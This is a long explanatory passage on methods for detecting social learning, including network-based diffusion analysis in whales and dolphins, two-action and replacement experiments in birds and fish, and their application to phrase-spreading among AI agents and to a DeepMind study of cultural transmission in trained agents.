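Each whale's chance of being next is its own rate divided by the total of 4.2. The baseline rate cancels out because it multiplies all three whales' rates. Seeing A learn next would be weak evidence for social learning, and seeing B learn next would be evidence against it, because A's chance is 48% with social learning and 33% without.

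If A does learn next, the other two can then learn from A as well, so their rates need recalculating. If B has a tie of 0.4 to A and C has none, B's rate rises to 1.8 while C's stays at 1.2, and B has a 60% chance of being next. C is then certain to be last. Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps gives the likelihood of the whole sequence A, B, C, which is 0.476 × 0.6 × 1, or about 0.29. Without social learning it would be ⅓ × ½ × 1, or about 0.17. The observed order is therefore about 1.7 times as probable if *s* is 2 as it is without social learning. This is very weak evidence, but the ratios from separate groups multiply, so ten groups with the same pattern would give a ratio of about 220.

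In a real study *s* is unknown, so researchers look for the value that makes the observed sequence most probable. A model with an adjustable *s* can never fit worse than one with *s* fixed at 0, so comparing them on fit alone would be unfair. To correct for this, researchers usually score models with the Akaike information criterion, which penalises each additional adjustable quantity. They can then convert the scores into weights that add up to 1 across the models compared.

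The calculation for the three whales used only the order in which they learned. This order-based version of NBDA needs no assumption about how the baseline rate changes over time, as long as it changes equally for every naive animal. For example, if a good year for fish doubled every whale's chance of inventing the technique, that would not change which whale was likely to learn next. The model can include differences between animals, such as sex or age, as separate influences on each animal's rate.

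The time-based version also uses the dates. For a whale that learned at time *t*, the likelihood is its learning rate at that moment multiplied by its chance of having stayed naive until then, exp(−∫₀ᵗ λᵢ(*u*) d*u*). If the baseline rate is 0.1 a year, a whale without informed companions has a 37% chance of still being naive after ten years. With *s* = 2 and a tie of 0.5 to an informed whale throughout, the chance falls to 14%. Dates add information, but they also bring back part of the earlier problem. In a group where every tie is equal, the order of learning gives no evidence of social learning, and the time-based version can only detect that learning speeds up as more animals know the behaviour. A change in the environment could also cause that increase.

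### Lobtail feeding in humpback whales

Humpback whales often hunt by blowing a ring of bubbles around a school of fish and lunging up through it. In 1980, observers in the Gulf of Maine saw one whale add a tail slap on the surface before diving to blow the bubbles, a technique called lobtail feeding. Herring stocks in the area had collapsed, while another prey fish, the sand lance, was booming. In *Do Whales Have Culture?* (Lee, 2013), Luke Rendell, who helped analyse the technique's spread, speculated that the slap may stop sand lance from jumping out of the water.

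By 2007, nearly 40% of the local whales had used the technique. In *Network-Based Diffusion Analysis Reveals Cultural Transmission of Lobtail Feeding in Humpback Whales*, Allen, Weinrich and colleagues (2013) traced its spread over those 27 years, using a database of 73,790 sightings (Cambridge Network, *Humpbacks share new feeding technique*). The analysis covered 653 whales that had each been seen again at least twenty times (Garland, Corkeron and colleagues, 2025, *Culture and conservation in baleen whales*). Whiten and Rutz counted 241 lobtail feeders among them. Lee gives 278 out of about 700, presumably because that count includes whales with fewer sightings.

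Allen and colleagues compared models in which whales could learn from their associates with models in which they could not. The models with social transmission had between 6 and 23 orders of magnitude more support, or at least a million times more. Where and when sand lance were plentiful also helped predict which whales took up the technique.

The sand lance result matters because a change in prey is the obvious ecological explanation for the spread. Each whale might have worked out the technique on its own when its prey changed, and whales that fed in the same places would then have started at about the same time. But if that were the whole explanation, knowing a whale's companions should have done little to help predict its use of the technique once the researchers knew where the sand lance were. Genes are even less likely to explain the spread itself, because a new gene variant spreads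 only through births and could hardly have reached over a third of a long-lived population in 27 years. Genes might still affect which whales learn most readily.

The factor of a million applies only to the models that the researchers compared. If every asocial model leaves out an important cause, the social model can have far more support than the others and still be wrong. Bennett Galef, a specialist in social learning who was not involved in the study, told Lee that animals that travel together might simply pick up the same behaviour at the same time. Simon Reader, a behavioural biologist, also thought that another explanation was possible, but considered the evidence for social learning pretty strong.

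### Sponges and shells

Some bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia, wear sponges over their beaks for protection while they search the seabed for buried prey. Most of these "spongers" are female, and nearly all belong to one matriline, a line of descent through mothers. Dolphins may therefore learn the habit from their mothers or inherit it genetically.

Krützen, Mann and colleagues (2005), in *Cultural transmission of tool use in bottlenose dolphins*, argued for social learning by trying to rule out other explanations for sponging. Dolphins that did not sponge also used the deep channels where others did, so habitat alone seemed an unlikely explanation. The team also considered ten ways dolphins might inherit the habit through nuclear genes and found none adequate. But the adult spongers were more closely related than expected by chance, which the team took to mean that they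 all descended from a recent "Sponging Eve". Critics replied that mitochondrial genes might predispose dolphins to sponging.

Fourteen years later, Wild, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-network-based diffusion analysis reveals vertical cultural transmission of sponge tool use*, tested these explanations against one another. They had encountered 5,300 groups of dolphins in the western part of Shark Bay over about eleven years, identified 76 spongers, and built four networks from the data:

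- *Mother and offspring*: a tie of 1 between a mother and her known offspring, and 0 for everyone else.
- *Other companions*: how often observers saw two dolphins together, leaving out mothers with their own offspring.
- *Habitat*: how much two dolphins' home ranges overlapped.
- *Genes*: how closely two dolphins were related, from 27 genetic markers.

Each network gets its own *s*, and the contributions add up inside the brackets of the NBDA formula. If genes explained sponging, close relatives of spongers should take it up sooner, including paternal relatives that spend little time with them. If habitat explained it, dolphins that shared the spongers' waters should take it up sooner. The models could also include each dolphin's sex, usual water depth and group size, and whether it belonged to the spongers' matriline.

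The model set with only the mother–offspring network received 84% of the total weight, and every other combination of networks received less than 10%. Wild and colleagues estimated that practically all the dolphins that learned to sponge had learned from their mothers, with a lower limit of 98.9%. Daughters learned far more readily than sons, perhaps because young males spend their time forming alliances instead of practising a difficult, solitary way of feeding.

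Having a mother who sponged affected how fast a dolphin learned, but belonging to the spongers' matriline, which shares mitochondrial DNA, had no detectable effect. A mother passes on both her mitochondrial DNA and her habits, so the two are correlated even if the DNA has no effect on behaviour. Biologists call this cultural hitchhiking. It shows how learning can produce the correlation between genes and behaviour that caused so much argument over chimpanzees.

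These percentages are based on only nine learners. Of the 62 spongers in the final sample, 44 seemed to be spongers already when the team first met them, so they could serve only as possible teachers. Wild and colleagues had to exclude nine of the remaining 18 because their mothers were unknown. Nine learners can still be enough, because most dolphins did not have a sponging mother. If one naive dolphin in ten had one, for example, the chance of all nine learners having one by luck would be one in a billion. But if some of the excluded nine had mothers that did not sponge, the estimate of nearly 100% is too high.

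The value of *s* is also easy to misread. In the best model, the estimated rate of learning from a sponging mother was 12 billion times the asocial rate. But every learner had a sponging mother, so the analysis had no case of invention from which to estimate the asocial rate. The upper limit on *s* is infinite, and the meaningful number is the lower limit of 33.

Genetic data were also incomplete, covering only 226 of the 415 dolphins, and the researchers gave pairs without data the population's average relatedness. This makes the genetic network less sensitive than the mother–offspring network, so its poor performance is weaker evidence than it would be with complete samples. Wild and colleagues cite separate evidence that spongers in the western gulf, unlike those in the east, are no more closely related than chance would predict.

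A second study by Wild's team, published in 2020, used the same approach on a much rarer habit called "shelling", in which a dolphin chases prey into a large, empty sea snail shell, lifts the shell to the surface with its beak, and shakes the contents into its mouth. The team identified 1,035 dolphins and saw shelling 42 times, by 19 individuals (University of Leeds, *Shelling out for dinner*). The analysis included 310 dolphins seen at least eleven times, 15 of them shellers (Science News Explores, *Dolphins can learn from their peers how to use shells as tools*). This time the pattern of shelling matched the network of companions better than it matched maternal ties, relatedness or shared habitat. The researchers estimated that 57% of shellers had learned from peers rather than on their own.

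Janet Mann, a co-author of the 2005 sponging study, was not convinced. She pointed out that the shells occur in particular habitats, and that dolphins that use those habitats find shells and meet one another more often. She also thought that the long time a calf spends with its mother might matter more than the analysis suggested. The analysis included home-range overlap to account for habitat, but this is a rough measure. Two dolphins can have nearly the same range while only one visits the patches where the shells lie. With 15 shellers, there is also little data for separating the effects of habitat and company when the two are correlated.

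The method gave different results for the two habits, which counts in its favour. Sponging takes place only in the deep channels, so if the companion network were mostly a stand-in for habitat, one might expect it to explain sponging well too, but it received little support there. This does not answer Mann's objection about shells, but it shows that the method does not automatically lead to the conclusion that dolphins learn from their companions.

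### When similar individuals keep company

Galef's and Mann's objections are examples of a problem that social scientists know well. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) separates it into two parts. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. Environmental confounding occurs when connected people share surroundings that affect them all. In the paper's example of homophily, two students become friends because both were recently injured, and both gain weight because of their injuries. An observer might conclude that one friend's weight gain influenced the other's.

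Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, use the example of two friends, Ian and Joey, to show that someone who only sees them both jump off a bridge cannot tell why they both jumped. Ian may have jumped because Joey inspired him. They may have become friends through a love of roller coasters, which comes from the same taste for thrills that makes them jump off bridges. Or the bridge may have been collapsing under them. Holding Joey back would make Ian less likely to jump only in the first case.

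They prove that this is a general problem. Suppose a hidden trait affects both whom individuals associate with and how they behave. Joey's past behaviour is then a clue to his own trait and, because Ian is his friend, to Ian's trait too. It therefore helps predict what Ian will do next, even if neither influences the other. Collecting more observations of the same kind does not help. Researchers need to measure the trait or make strong assumptions about how the process works.

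NBDA has the same weakness. Suppose ten of twenty whales have a taste for sand lance that makes them five times as likely as the others to invent lobtail feeding. Whales associate only with others of their own type, and no whale learns from another. The second whale to start lobtail feeding will be an associate of the first about 71% of the time, compared with 47% if all twenty were equally inventive. A researcher who did not know about the taste for sand lance would estimate an *s* above zero, and with enough whales the apparent support for social learning could become very strong.

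Knowing who named whom as a friend does not solve the problem either. Earlier researchers studying obesity among friends argued that if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, social influence should make Joey affect Ian more than the reverse, whereas a shared environment should affect both alike. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people in which a hidden trait shaped both friendships and outcomes but nobody influenced anybody. The same asymmetry still appeared in about 77% of 5,000 runs.

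Researchers can partly remedy this by measuring either the traits that affect the behaviour or those that affect the ties. Allen and colleagues did some of this by including the distribution of sand lance, and Wild and colleagues did more by including sex, water depth, home ranges and relatedness. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* gives a pessimistic assessment of this approach, since a full list of the relevant traits is hard to draw up and expensive to measure. Shalizi and Thomas describe another remedy, which is to find someone who is as similar to Ian as Joey is but cannot have influenced him. If Joey predicts Ian's behaviour better than this person does, the difference is presumably due to influence.

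A behaviour can also create the social ties that researchers then use to explain it. Spongers in Shark Bay associate more with other spongers than with dolphins that do not sponge. If these ties formed after the dolphins learned to sponge, a network built from sightings over the whole study would wrongly suggest that they had learned from their associates. The mother–offspring network avoids this problem because a calf's tie to its mother exists before the calf learns to sponge. The sponging result is therefore more convincing than the shelling result, even though it is based on only nine learners.

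### Missing ties and unseen lessons

A network built from sightings is also only a sample of the real network of relationships. In *Constructing, conducting and interpreting animal social network analysis*, Farine and Whitehead (2015) warn that even a few missing ties can change the structure of the whole. Researchers can leave out rarely seen animals to make the remaining ties more accurate, but this may remove the link through which a behaviour travelled. Wild and colleagues ran simulations to find the best compromise for sponging, and kept only dolphins seen at least seven times, which reduced the sample from more than 1,000 to 415.

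Random errors in the ties will usually hide social learning rather than create false evidence of it, because they weaken the link between the network and the order of learning. Whalen and Hoppitt tested NBDA on thousands of simulated diffusions and concluded that it works under a wide range of conditions and may be accurate even when some of its assumptions fail. But errors are not always random. An observer who sees one whale two hundred times and another twenty times will probably record lobtail feeding sooner in the first whale, even if both learned it in the same week.

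The order of learning is uncertain, because researchers record when they first saw an animal perform a behaviour, which may be long after the animal learned it. This is a small problem for sponging, because spongers carry a sponge 96% of the time when they forage. But shelling lasts only seconds, and researchers saw it 42 times among 19 dolphins, or about twice each. A dolphin could easily have been shelling for years before anyone noticed. The University of Leeds accepts that the counts of shelling events and shellers are probably both too low.

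Even a perfect record of who spent time with whom would not show who watched whom. Two whales may surface together all summer without one ever seeing the other feed. Farine and Whitehead recommend choosing ties that match the process under study, such as sexual contact for a sexually transmitted disease. They add that time spent together can be the better measure when interactions are rare or happen under water, because observers would miss many of them.

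On land, researchers can sometimes record which animals watched others perform a behaviour, so they don't have to rely on time spent together. Hobaiter, Poisot and colleagues (2014), in *Social Network Analysis Shows Direct Evidence for Social Transmission of Tool Use*, had such records for wild chimpanzees that had begun to soak up water with moss. In *Wild primates copy higher-ranked individuals in a social transmission experiment*, researchers noted from video which monkeys were attending each time one of them worked a food box, and estimated the rate of transmission per observation. With these records, a tie can measure how many times one animal watched another perform the behaviour. Homophily remains a problem, since animals may choose to watch those that resemble them, but researchers at least know that the learner had a chance to learn from another animal.

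### Networks for AI agents

An NBDA of AI agents would need at least three networks, which correspond fairly closely to those in the dolphin studies.

| Explanation | Ties between dolphins | Ties between AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Social learning | Mother and offspring; time spent together | Whether one agent has read another's text, and how often |
| Shared training, or genes | Relatedness | Whether both run on the same model |
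| Shared circumstances, or habitat | Overlap of home ranges | How much of their instructions, tools and tasks they share |

The network of who read whom must record the direction of each link, because an agent can read another's messages without being read in return. The network must also change over time. An agent that opens a message board at noon can learn only from what others have posted by then. Complete logs would show exactly when a message containing "the kettle is on" entered an agent's context. Such logs would be closer to Hobaiter's records of chimpanzees watching one another than to anything a whale researcher can collect.

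Suppose agent A has just used the phrase. Agent B has read A's message but runs on a different model with different instructions. Agent C has the same model and instructions as A but has read none of A's messages. B is more likely than C to use the phrase next if agents learn it by reading it, while C is more likely to if it comes from shared training or instructions. From many such cases, NBDA can estimate a separate *s* for each network, as it did for dolphins.

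This works only if the three networks differ. In the original kettle example, the twenty agents in the first group might all share one model and one set of instructions and read one another's messages. All three networks would then connect the same pairs of agents, and no statistical method could separate them. The company would need some agents that share a model but do not read each other's messages, and some that read each other's messages but run on different models. Alternatively, it could give every agent the same model, leaving only two networks to separate.

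A message board that everyone reads constantly creates a similar difficulty. All the ties are equal, so the order in which agents take up a phrase carries no information. If agents opened the board at different times, the order would carry some information.

Homophily would be common among agents, and partly automatic. Software that assigns work may put agents with similar tasks in the same channel. An agent that searches a shared archive for notes on long tests will mostly find notes by other agents that run long tests, and these are the agents most likely to invent a phrase for the same occasion. The comparison that Shalizi and Thomas describe should be easier among agents than among whales. A researcher could look for agents that had the same task and belonged to the same channel but never opened the message in question. If these agents take up the phrase as often as those that opened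 the message, it probably made no difference.

The hidden traits are also easier to measure in AI agents than in whales, at least for the company that runs the agents, because it can record their weights and contexts. A whale researcher can never be sure of having measured everything that makes a whale inventive.

Agents also read text that did not come from other agents. If a manager puts the phrase in a shared document and agents open it one after another, the phrase may appear to pass from the early readers to the later ones. The analysis therefore has to include documents, web pages and tool outputs as possible sources. Otherwise researchers will conclude that the agents transmitted something that each of them got from the same file.

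NBDA counts only the first time an individual performs a behaviour and treats that individual as informed from then on. This assumption fits agents badly, because an agent that restarts without its notes is no longer informed. A researcher should count it as a new, naive individual. Its messages from before the restart may still be on the board, however, so the source of a tie has to be the text rather than the agent currently running.

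Copying can also make shared training look responsible for a behaviour when it is not. In another simulation, Shalizi and Thomas gave people one of two fixed traits and made ties more likely between people with the same trait. Each person started with a random choice and then copied their neighbours. Over time, the choice became associated with the trait, although the trait had no effect on it. In one run, the association later reversed. The same kind of association could arise among agents that run on the same model and mostly read one another's writing. One model's agents might all end up writing "the kettle is on" and another's "tests are cooking". An investigator might attribute the difference to the models, when it began by chance and spread as the agents read and copied one another.

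## Great tits: introducing a behaviour and watching it spread

Researchers who study whales and dolphins have to wait for a new habit to appear, then use statistics to work out whether social contact, genes or habitat explains its spread. An experimenter who introduces the habit can decide where it starts and what form it takes. Lucy Aplin and colleagues introduced one to wild great tits, small songbirds that forage in loose flocks in winter, and published the results in *Nature* in December 2014.

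The team worked in Wytham Woods near Oxford, where most of the roughly one thousand great tits wear a leg ring with an electronic tag. They built a puzzle box with a sliding door that a bird could push either left or right to reach a mealworm. The box recorded which bird came and which way it pushed the door.

According to the University of Oxford's *Birds conform to local ‘traditions’* (2014), the team caught two males from each of eight local populations. They trained the males from five populations to open the box, some by pushing left and others by pushing right, depending on the population. They taught the males from the other three nothing, to control for any effect of capture itself. They then released the birds where they had caught them and put out boxes.

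All five seeded populations came to strongly favour the side that their trained males used. The preference grew over time, and after four weeks almost every bird had settled on one side. Birds in the control populations took much longer to learn to open the box. Wild, Chimento and colleagues, who later worked with the same populations, put the number of learners at 414 in *Complex foraging behaviours in wild birds emerge from social learning and recombination* (2022). Network-based diffusion analysis linked the spread to the birds' social ties.

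### Why two solutions are better than one

Left and right are seeded variants, equally good forms of one behaviour that an experimenter introduces into different groups. Biologists call this a two-action design. If Aplin's team had trained every male to push left, the only evidence of social learning would have been that the seeded populations learned faster than the controls. Those birds might have learned faster because they were bolder or hungrier, and pushed left because great tits find that easier.

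Using two variants rules out genetic and ecological explanations, because the researchers chose which populations got left-pushing males. Genes or habitat might make one population quicker at the box than another, or even make it favour the left, but they could explain the result only if the populations that naturally favoured the left happened to be the ones where the team released left-pushers. Independent invention doesn't explain the result either, since birds that each learned alone should end up with a similar mix of left and right everywhere.

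If each population had an even chance of favouring either side for some local reason, all five would match their trained males by coincidence one time in 32, or about 3%. Having 414 learners does not make this coincidence less likely, because a local cause would affect all the birds in a population together. Using more populations would make it less likely, and with ten the chance would fall to one in 1,024.

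Chimento, Alarcón-Nieto and Aplin (2024), in *Immigrant birds learn from socially observed differences in payoffs*, used many more groups, dividing 144 wild-caught great tits into 18 captive groups of eight, each with one trained tutor. The behaviour spread in 17 groups, and 97.3% of the other birds' solutions matched the tutor's. The preference for the tutor's side was only about 3% weaker in groups where both sides gave the same food than in groups where the tutor's side gave better food. In four groups the original tutor failed to open the box, and no other bird opened it until the researchers supplied a new tutor.

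It is less clear what a great tit learns from another. Whiten and Rutz mention that the two sides of the door in the Wytham experiment had different colours, so the trained birds pushed either the blue side to the right or the pink side to the left. A bird that had learned only to go for the blue side would still have pushed it to the right. The form of the behaviour clearly passed between birds, but they need not have copied a movement, the kind of copying Tennie doubts in apes.

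### What happened a year later

When the team put the boxes out again the following winter, each population still favoured its own side, although only 40% of the birds were survivors from the previous year. How strongly this supports a tradition depends on how strong the preference was. If every survivor kept to the old side out of habit and every newcomer chose at random, the old side would still get 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of the choices, even though no newcomer had learned from another bird. With the same turnover each year, this would fall to 58% a year later and 53% the year after that.

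The newcomers' behaviour helps distinguish a tradition from habit among the surviving birds. Whiten and Rutz report that fidelity to the local variant stayed high as new recruits joined, and Wild, Chimento and colleagues report that the behaviour passed rapidly to the second generation. Both findings fit a tradition much better than habit among the survivors.

Aplin's team also argued that great tits conform, meaning that they are disproportionately likely to copy the majority. If 70% of a population pushes left, a newcomer that copies a random bird will push left 70% of the time, so on average the majority will stay the same size. A conformist will push left more often than that, so the majority will grow, as it did in Wytham. According to the University of Oxford, birds that knew both solutions mostly used the local one, and birds that moved to an area with the opposite preference were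 likely to switch.

That claim has held up less well. When Chimento and colleagues swapped birds between captive groups with opposite traditions, those moved to a similar environment with equal rewards used the local side for only 1.4% of their solutions. Weighting each bird equally raises the figure to 21%, still far from a general switch. When the local side gave better food, the newcomers mostly switched to it. *Conformity and individual preference shape nest material use in zebra finches* describes the evidence for conformity in animals generally as mixed and controversial. Traditions may not need conformity. Pesendorfer, Gunhold and colleagues (2009), in *The Maintenance of Traditions in Marmosets*, set out to test whether individual habit alone could keep a group's behaviour stable. But habit can do so only while the same individuals remain, and newcomers still have to acquire the behaviour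 somehow.

### Chains, replacement and groups without a teacher

The Wytham experiment used an open diffusion design, in which researchers release a trained animal into a group and let any animal watch any other. This is the most natural arrangement, and it can show whether a behaviour spreads and through whom. But the trained animals usually remain in the group, so every learner might have learned directly from them. If so, the behaviour could die out as soon as they left.

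A transmission chain removes this possibility. One animal learns from the trained demonstrator, a naive animal learns from that learner, and so on. Each animal after the first therefore has only an earlier learner to copy. Chains are a severe test because errors accumulate. If each animal copies the variant correctly 90% of the time, the variant has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of passing intact through ten animals. The links can also be whole groups. In one experiment that Whiten and Rutz describe, researchers introduced into each of two chimpanzee groups a different two-step way of getting food from a box. Each method spread within its group, then to a second group, and then to a third.

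A control group with no demonstrator shows how often animals discover the behaviour on their own. In the chimpanzee experiment, no animal got food out of the box before the researchers introduced a method, and none did in two further groups that never had a demonstrator.

In a replacement experiment, researchers replace a group's members one at a time with naive ones until no founders remain. Stanley, Kendal and colleagues (2008) did this with guppies in *The effects of group size, rate of turnover and disruption to demonstration*. They hung a narrow tube vertically in the tank with food at the top, so a fish had to swim straight up to eat. Guppies do not normally swim this way, and in pilot tests inexperienced fish almost never reached the food alone. The researchers trained the founders over 11 days, starting with the tube horizontal and tilting it a little further each time.

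Nine groups of four began with trained founders, and another five began with founders that had seen the tube just as often, but always empty. Each group then had two ten-minute trials a day for ten days, and the researchers replaced one fish in each group every evening. After four days all the founders were gone, yet the groups that had started with trained founders still reached the food faster. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, so the evidence is decent but not overwhelming. Guppies have also passed a version of the test with two variants. *Fishy culture in a changing world* (Brown and Webster, 2025) describes an experiment in which Laland and Williams trained founders to take one of two routes to food. Groups still preferred that route three days after the last founder had left.

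Stanley and colleagues then varied group size, this time with platyfish. Groups of six kept the behaviour better than groups of two. But replacing one fish a day removes half of a pair and only a sixth of a group of six, so the team added groups of four and replaced two of their fish a day. The comparison showed that the larger groups had done better because their turnover was slower, and that size itself had no direct effect.

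The company with the kettle agents could run the same experiment. It would instruct one agent to write "the kettle is on", let the others read its messages, and then replace the agents one by one. It would have to replace the instructed agent early because, unlike a trained bird, that agent will never stop using the phrase, and would otherwise act as a committed minority that keeps it in use indefinitely. If the company replaces half the agents every hour, the phrase may die out even though it would have survived slower turnover.

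### When the variants are not equal

A two-action design depends on the animals having no strong preference of their own. *Wild parrots exhibit age-dependent conformity when learning about novel food* (Penndorf, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) showed how much this matters in sulphur-crested cockatoos, large parrots that live in Sydney. The researchers offered the birds a new food, almonds in their shells, dyed red or blue. They trained two birds to eat blue almonds at one communal roost and two to eat red ones at another, and left a third roost without a trained bird.

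There is very good evidence that the cockatoos learned from one another to eat the almonds. At the control roost, no bird touched the almonds for three days, though they were available for up to two hours a day. On the fourth day, a young female arrived that had watched other cockatoos eat them 130 times at the blue-trained roost. She began to eat, others joined within ten minutes, and 15 more birds had started eating the almonds by the end of the session. The habit spread from four trained birds to 349 birds at five roosts. For the three main roosts, the researchers estimated that 99.9% of the learning was social, with a lower limit of 96.5%.

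The colours, however, did not become traditions. Both birds trained on blue switched mainly to red on the first day, and all three roosts ended up preferring red. The researchers then tried to encourage a preference for blue at two further roosts by offering only blue almonds on the day an experienced bird arrived. Thirty-nine naive birds started on blue, but each roost's preference for it disappeared within a day of red becoming available. Penndorf and colleagues think cockatoos probably like red. If the researchers had trained birds only on red, every roost would have matched its demonstrators, and they might have reported a tradition of eating red almonds.

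Something similar happened with vervet monkeys in South Africa. In *Wild primates copy higher-ranked individuals in a social transmission experiment*, Charlotte Canteloup and colleagues gave two wild groups, one of 28 and one of 12, eight boxes that opened either by lifting a lid or by pulling a drawer. Instead of training a demonstrator, they waited to see which monkey in each group would open a box first. By luck, it was the top-ranking female in the larger group, who lifted the lid, and the top-ranking male in the smaller group, who pulled the drawer. Nineteen monkeys in the larger group and ten in the smaller one eventually opened a box.

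Canteloup's team tested whether seeing another monkey lift the lid made an observer more likely to lift it too, or drew the observer to the box and made both techniques more likely. The model in which monkeys learned only the technique they had seen received 64% of the support, while models in which watching helped equally with both received 9%. But a monkey that had mastered one technique became about 31 times as likely to discover the other on its own, and all but one of the monkeys came to prefer lifting. Lifting may have been easier, or the monkeys may have followed the majority. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had only two groups and the researchers didn't assign demonstrators.

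The vervets copied the technique faithfully when they first learned it, but the difference between the groups still disappeared. A tradition lasts only if individuals also keep doing what they first learned once they know the alternative.

With AI agents, it is easy to check in advance whether two variants are equal. The company could plant "the kettle is on" in some groups and "the pot is on" in others, but it should first measure how often fresh copies use each phrase. If the model strongly favours "kettle", that phrase is comparable to the red almond. The company should also test copies that have already read both phrases, because a preference may appear only when an agent can choose between them.

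### Moving the animals instead

Researchers can also move individuals into a group that already has the behaviour. French grunts, reef fish that live in the Virgin Islands, rest by day at particular coral heads and swim to seagrass beds at dusk along fixed routes. According to Brown and Webster, schools keep the same resting places for at least three years, although their members seldom live beyond two. Helfman and Schultz (1984), in *Social transmission of behavioural traditions in a coral reef fish*, moved fish to new sites and let them follow the residents. The newcomers took up the local routes and kept returning to the new sites when no residents were present, so they had learned the way.

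Other fish had no residents to learn from, because the researchers had removed the residents. Helfman and Schultz report that these fish showed no such sense of direction and did not return. Brown and Webster describe them as keeping to headings they would have used at home. On either account, they did not find the local route, as they should have if the reef's layout led any grunt along it. *Collective animal navigation and migratory culture* reports a comparable result in white storks. Young storks that researchers moved to another area followed the local storks' migration routes, but young storks scattered widely if researchers held them back until all the others had left.

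In cross-fostering, researchers move individuals before they have learned anything. In the main example, Tore Slagsvold and Karen Wiebe swapped eggs between great tits and blue tits. A weakness of the design is that foster parents also choose what the chicks eat, so a chick may acquire a taste for treetop caterpillars without watching anyone hunt for them. Olivé-Muñiz, Pagani-Núñez and colleagues also note in *Did you learn what to eat from your parents* that the only direct evidence of how birds acquire their feeding habits in natural conditions comes from one cross-fostering study.

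The outcomes of these experiments have different meanings:

| Experiment | If the individual takes up the local behaviour | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Move it to a group with residents | Its genes do not fix the behaviour, but the cause may be the residents or the place | The behaviour may be inherited, or the individual may be keeping an earlier habit |
| Move it to the same place without residents | The place is enough to produce the behaviour | If individuals moved among residents do take it up, they probably learn it from them |
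| Have another species raise it | The foster parents, or the conditions they provide, shape the behaviour | Inheritance is likely, unless it learned from its own species later |

A newcomer that keeps its old behaviour may still have learned it from others. When the rewards were equal, the great tits that Chimento and colleagues swapped between groups mostly kept their old solution. A researcher who did not know their history might have concluded that they were born to push left, but they had learned to do so from a tutor a few weeks earlier.

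With agents, the company can remove that ambiguity by moving two copies of the same agent from the kettle group to the other group, one with its notes and one without. If only the copy with notes still writes "the kettle is on", the phrase was in the notes. The company can also do the equivalent of cross-fostering by placing an agent that runs on a different model in the kettle group. If that agent never writes the phrase on its own but starts to after reading the group's messages, shared training cannot be the reason.

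### What an animal can learn and what it did learn

Like the ball-and-drawer experiment at Chimfunshi, the great tit study shows that animals can pass on a behaviour, not that any existing habit arose that way. Whiten and Rutz mention British tits, which famously learned to tear open the tops of milk bottles on doorsteps. Two biologists, Fisher and Hinde, used amateur birdwatchers' reports to map the habit's spread over several decades. The Wytham experiment makes it much more believable that tits learned this from one another. But birds in the control populations also eventually learned to open the puzzle box, so many tits may have worked out how to open milk bottles for themselves.

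Transmission may also be easier in an experiment than in nature, because the researchers supply an expert and keep the box full of mealworms. And birds that pass on one behaviour may not pass on a harder one. Wild, Chimento and colleagues introduced a box with a dial as well as the sliding door, and then a box that gave its best reward only to birds that used both. Great tits learned to solve it, but they mostly learned the separate actions from others and combined them on their own. No single tradition emerged for the combined solution. An observer who saw only that a population could open the difficult box might have concluded that the birds learned the whole sequence from each other.

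Linking experimental results to behaviour in the wild therefore requires other evidence. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* treats the chimpanzee chain experiments as support for the view that differences between wild communities are cultural. This is reasonable because field surveys had already found the differences, and the main doubt was whether chimpanzees could maintain them by learning. Whiten and Rutz count at least seven methods that provide evidence of culture in chimpanzee tool use.

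If the company seeded its phrase in fresh groups and watched it spread, the same gap would remain, because the original twenty agents could still have taken "the kettle is on" from a shared document. But the experiment would also measure how many times an agent typically reads the phrase before using it, which the company could compare with its old logs. If fresh copies need to read it about thirty times and most of the original agents used it after reading it twice, the original agents probably got it from somewhere else.

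## AI agents with a teacher or a message board, compared with agents alone

Seeding a phrase among the kettle agents is useful only if the agents can learn from one another. Researchers can test whether they can by comparing agents that have a teacher, or can read one another's work, with agents that have neither. The agents working alone serve as the control, like the animal groups that never had a trained demonstrator.

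### Following a teacher and remembering the lesson

One of the first careful tests predates today's language-model agents. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that Google DeepMind trained in a simulated three-dimensional world called GoalCycle3D. An agent has to visit several coloured spheres repeatedly in the right order, gaining a point for each correct sphere and losing one for each wrong one. The order changes with every attempt and nothing in the landscape reveals it, so with five spheres a random guess is right one time in twelve. The agent can watch an expert, a simple program that knows the order, move around the same world.

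The researchers rewarded the agent only for its own points, never for imitating the expert. But they also trained it to predict where the expert was, and without this training it ignored the expert and scored nothing. They froze the weights after training, so the agent could learn during a test only through its short-term memory, much as a language-model agent learns only through its context.

They then tested the agent in new worlds under three conditions. The expert was there throughout (*A*_full), disappeared halfway (*A*_half), or never appeared (*A*_solo). If *E* is the expert's own score, the cultural transmission score is

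CT = ½ × (*A*_full − *A*_solo) / *E* + ½ × (*A*_half − *A*_solo) / *E*

Suppose the expert scores 20, which is about what it gets with four spheres in the paper's supplement. An agent that follows it perfectly but remembers nothing scores 20 with the expert present, 10 if the expert leaves halfway, and 0 alone. Its transmission score is ½ × 20/20 + ½ × 10/20 = 0.75. Some other invented agents show what the score can and can't tell apart:

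| Agent | Expert throughout | Expert for half | Alone | Transmission score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows and remembers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows but forgets | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers imperfectly | 16 | 14 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Solves the task without help | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The first two agents do equally well while the expert is there and differ only in the half condition. This difference matters because a tradition has to continue after the demonstrator leaves. Bennett Galef made the same point about animals in 1988. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the preprint of the DeepMind study, quotes him as saying that the behaviour has to come under the control of something other than the leader's presence.

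The preprint also acknowledges that the score does not distinguish well between perfect following and a mixture of imperfect following and imperfect memory, as in the second and third rows. But a pure follower cannot score above 0.75. The DeepMind agent scored 0.85 in open worlds with four spheres, with a recorded human as the expert, so it must have remembered something.

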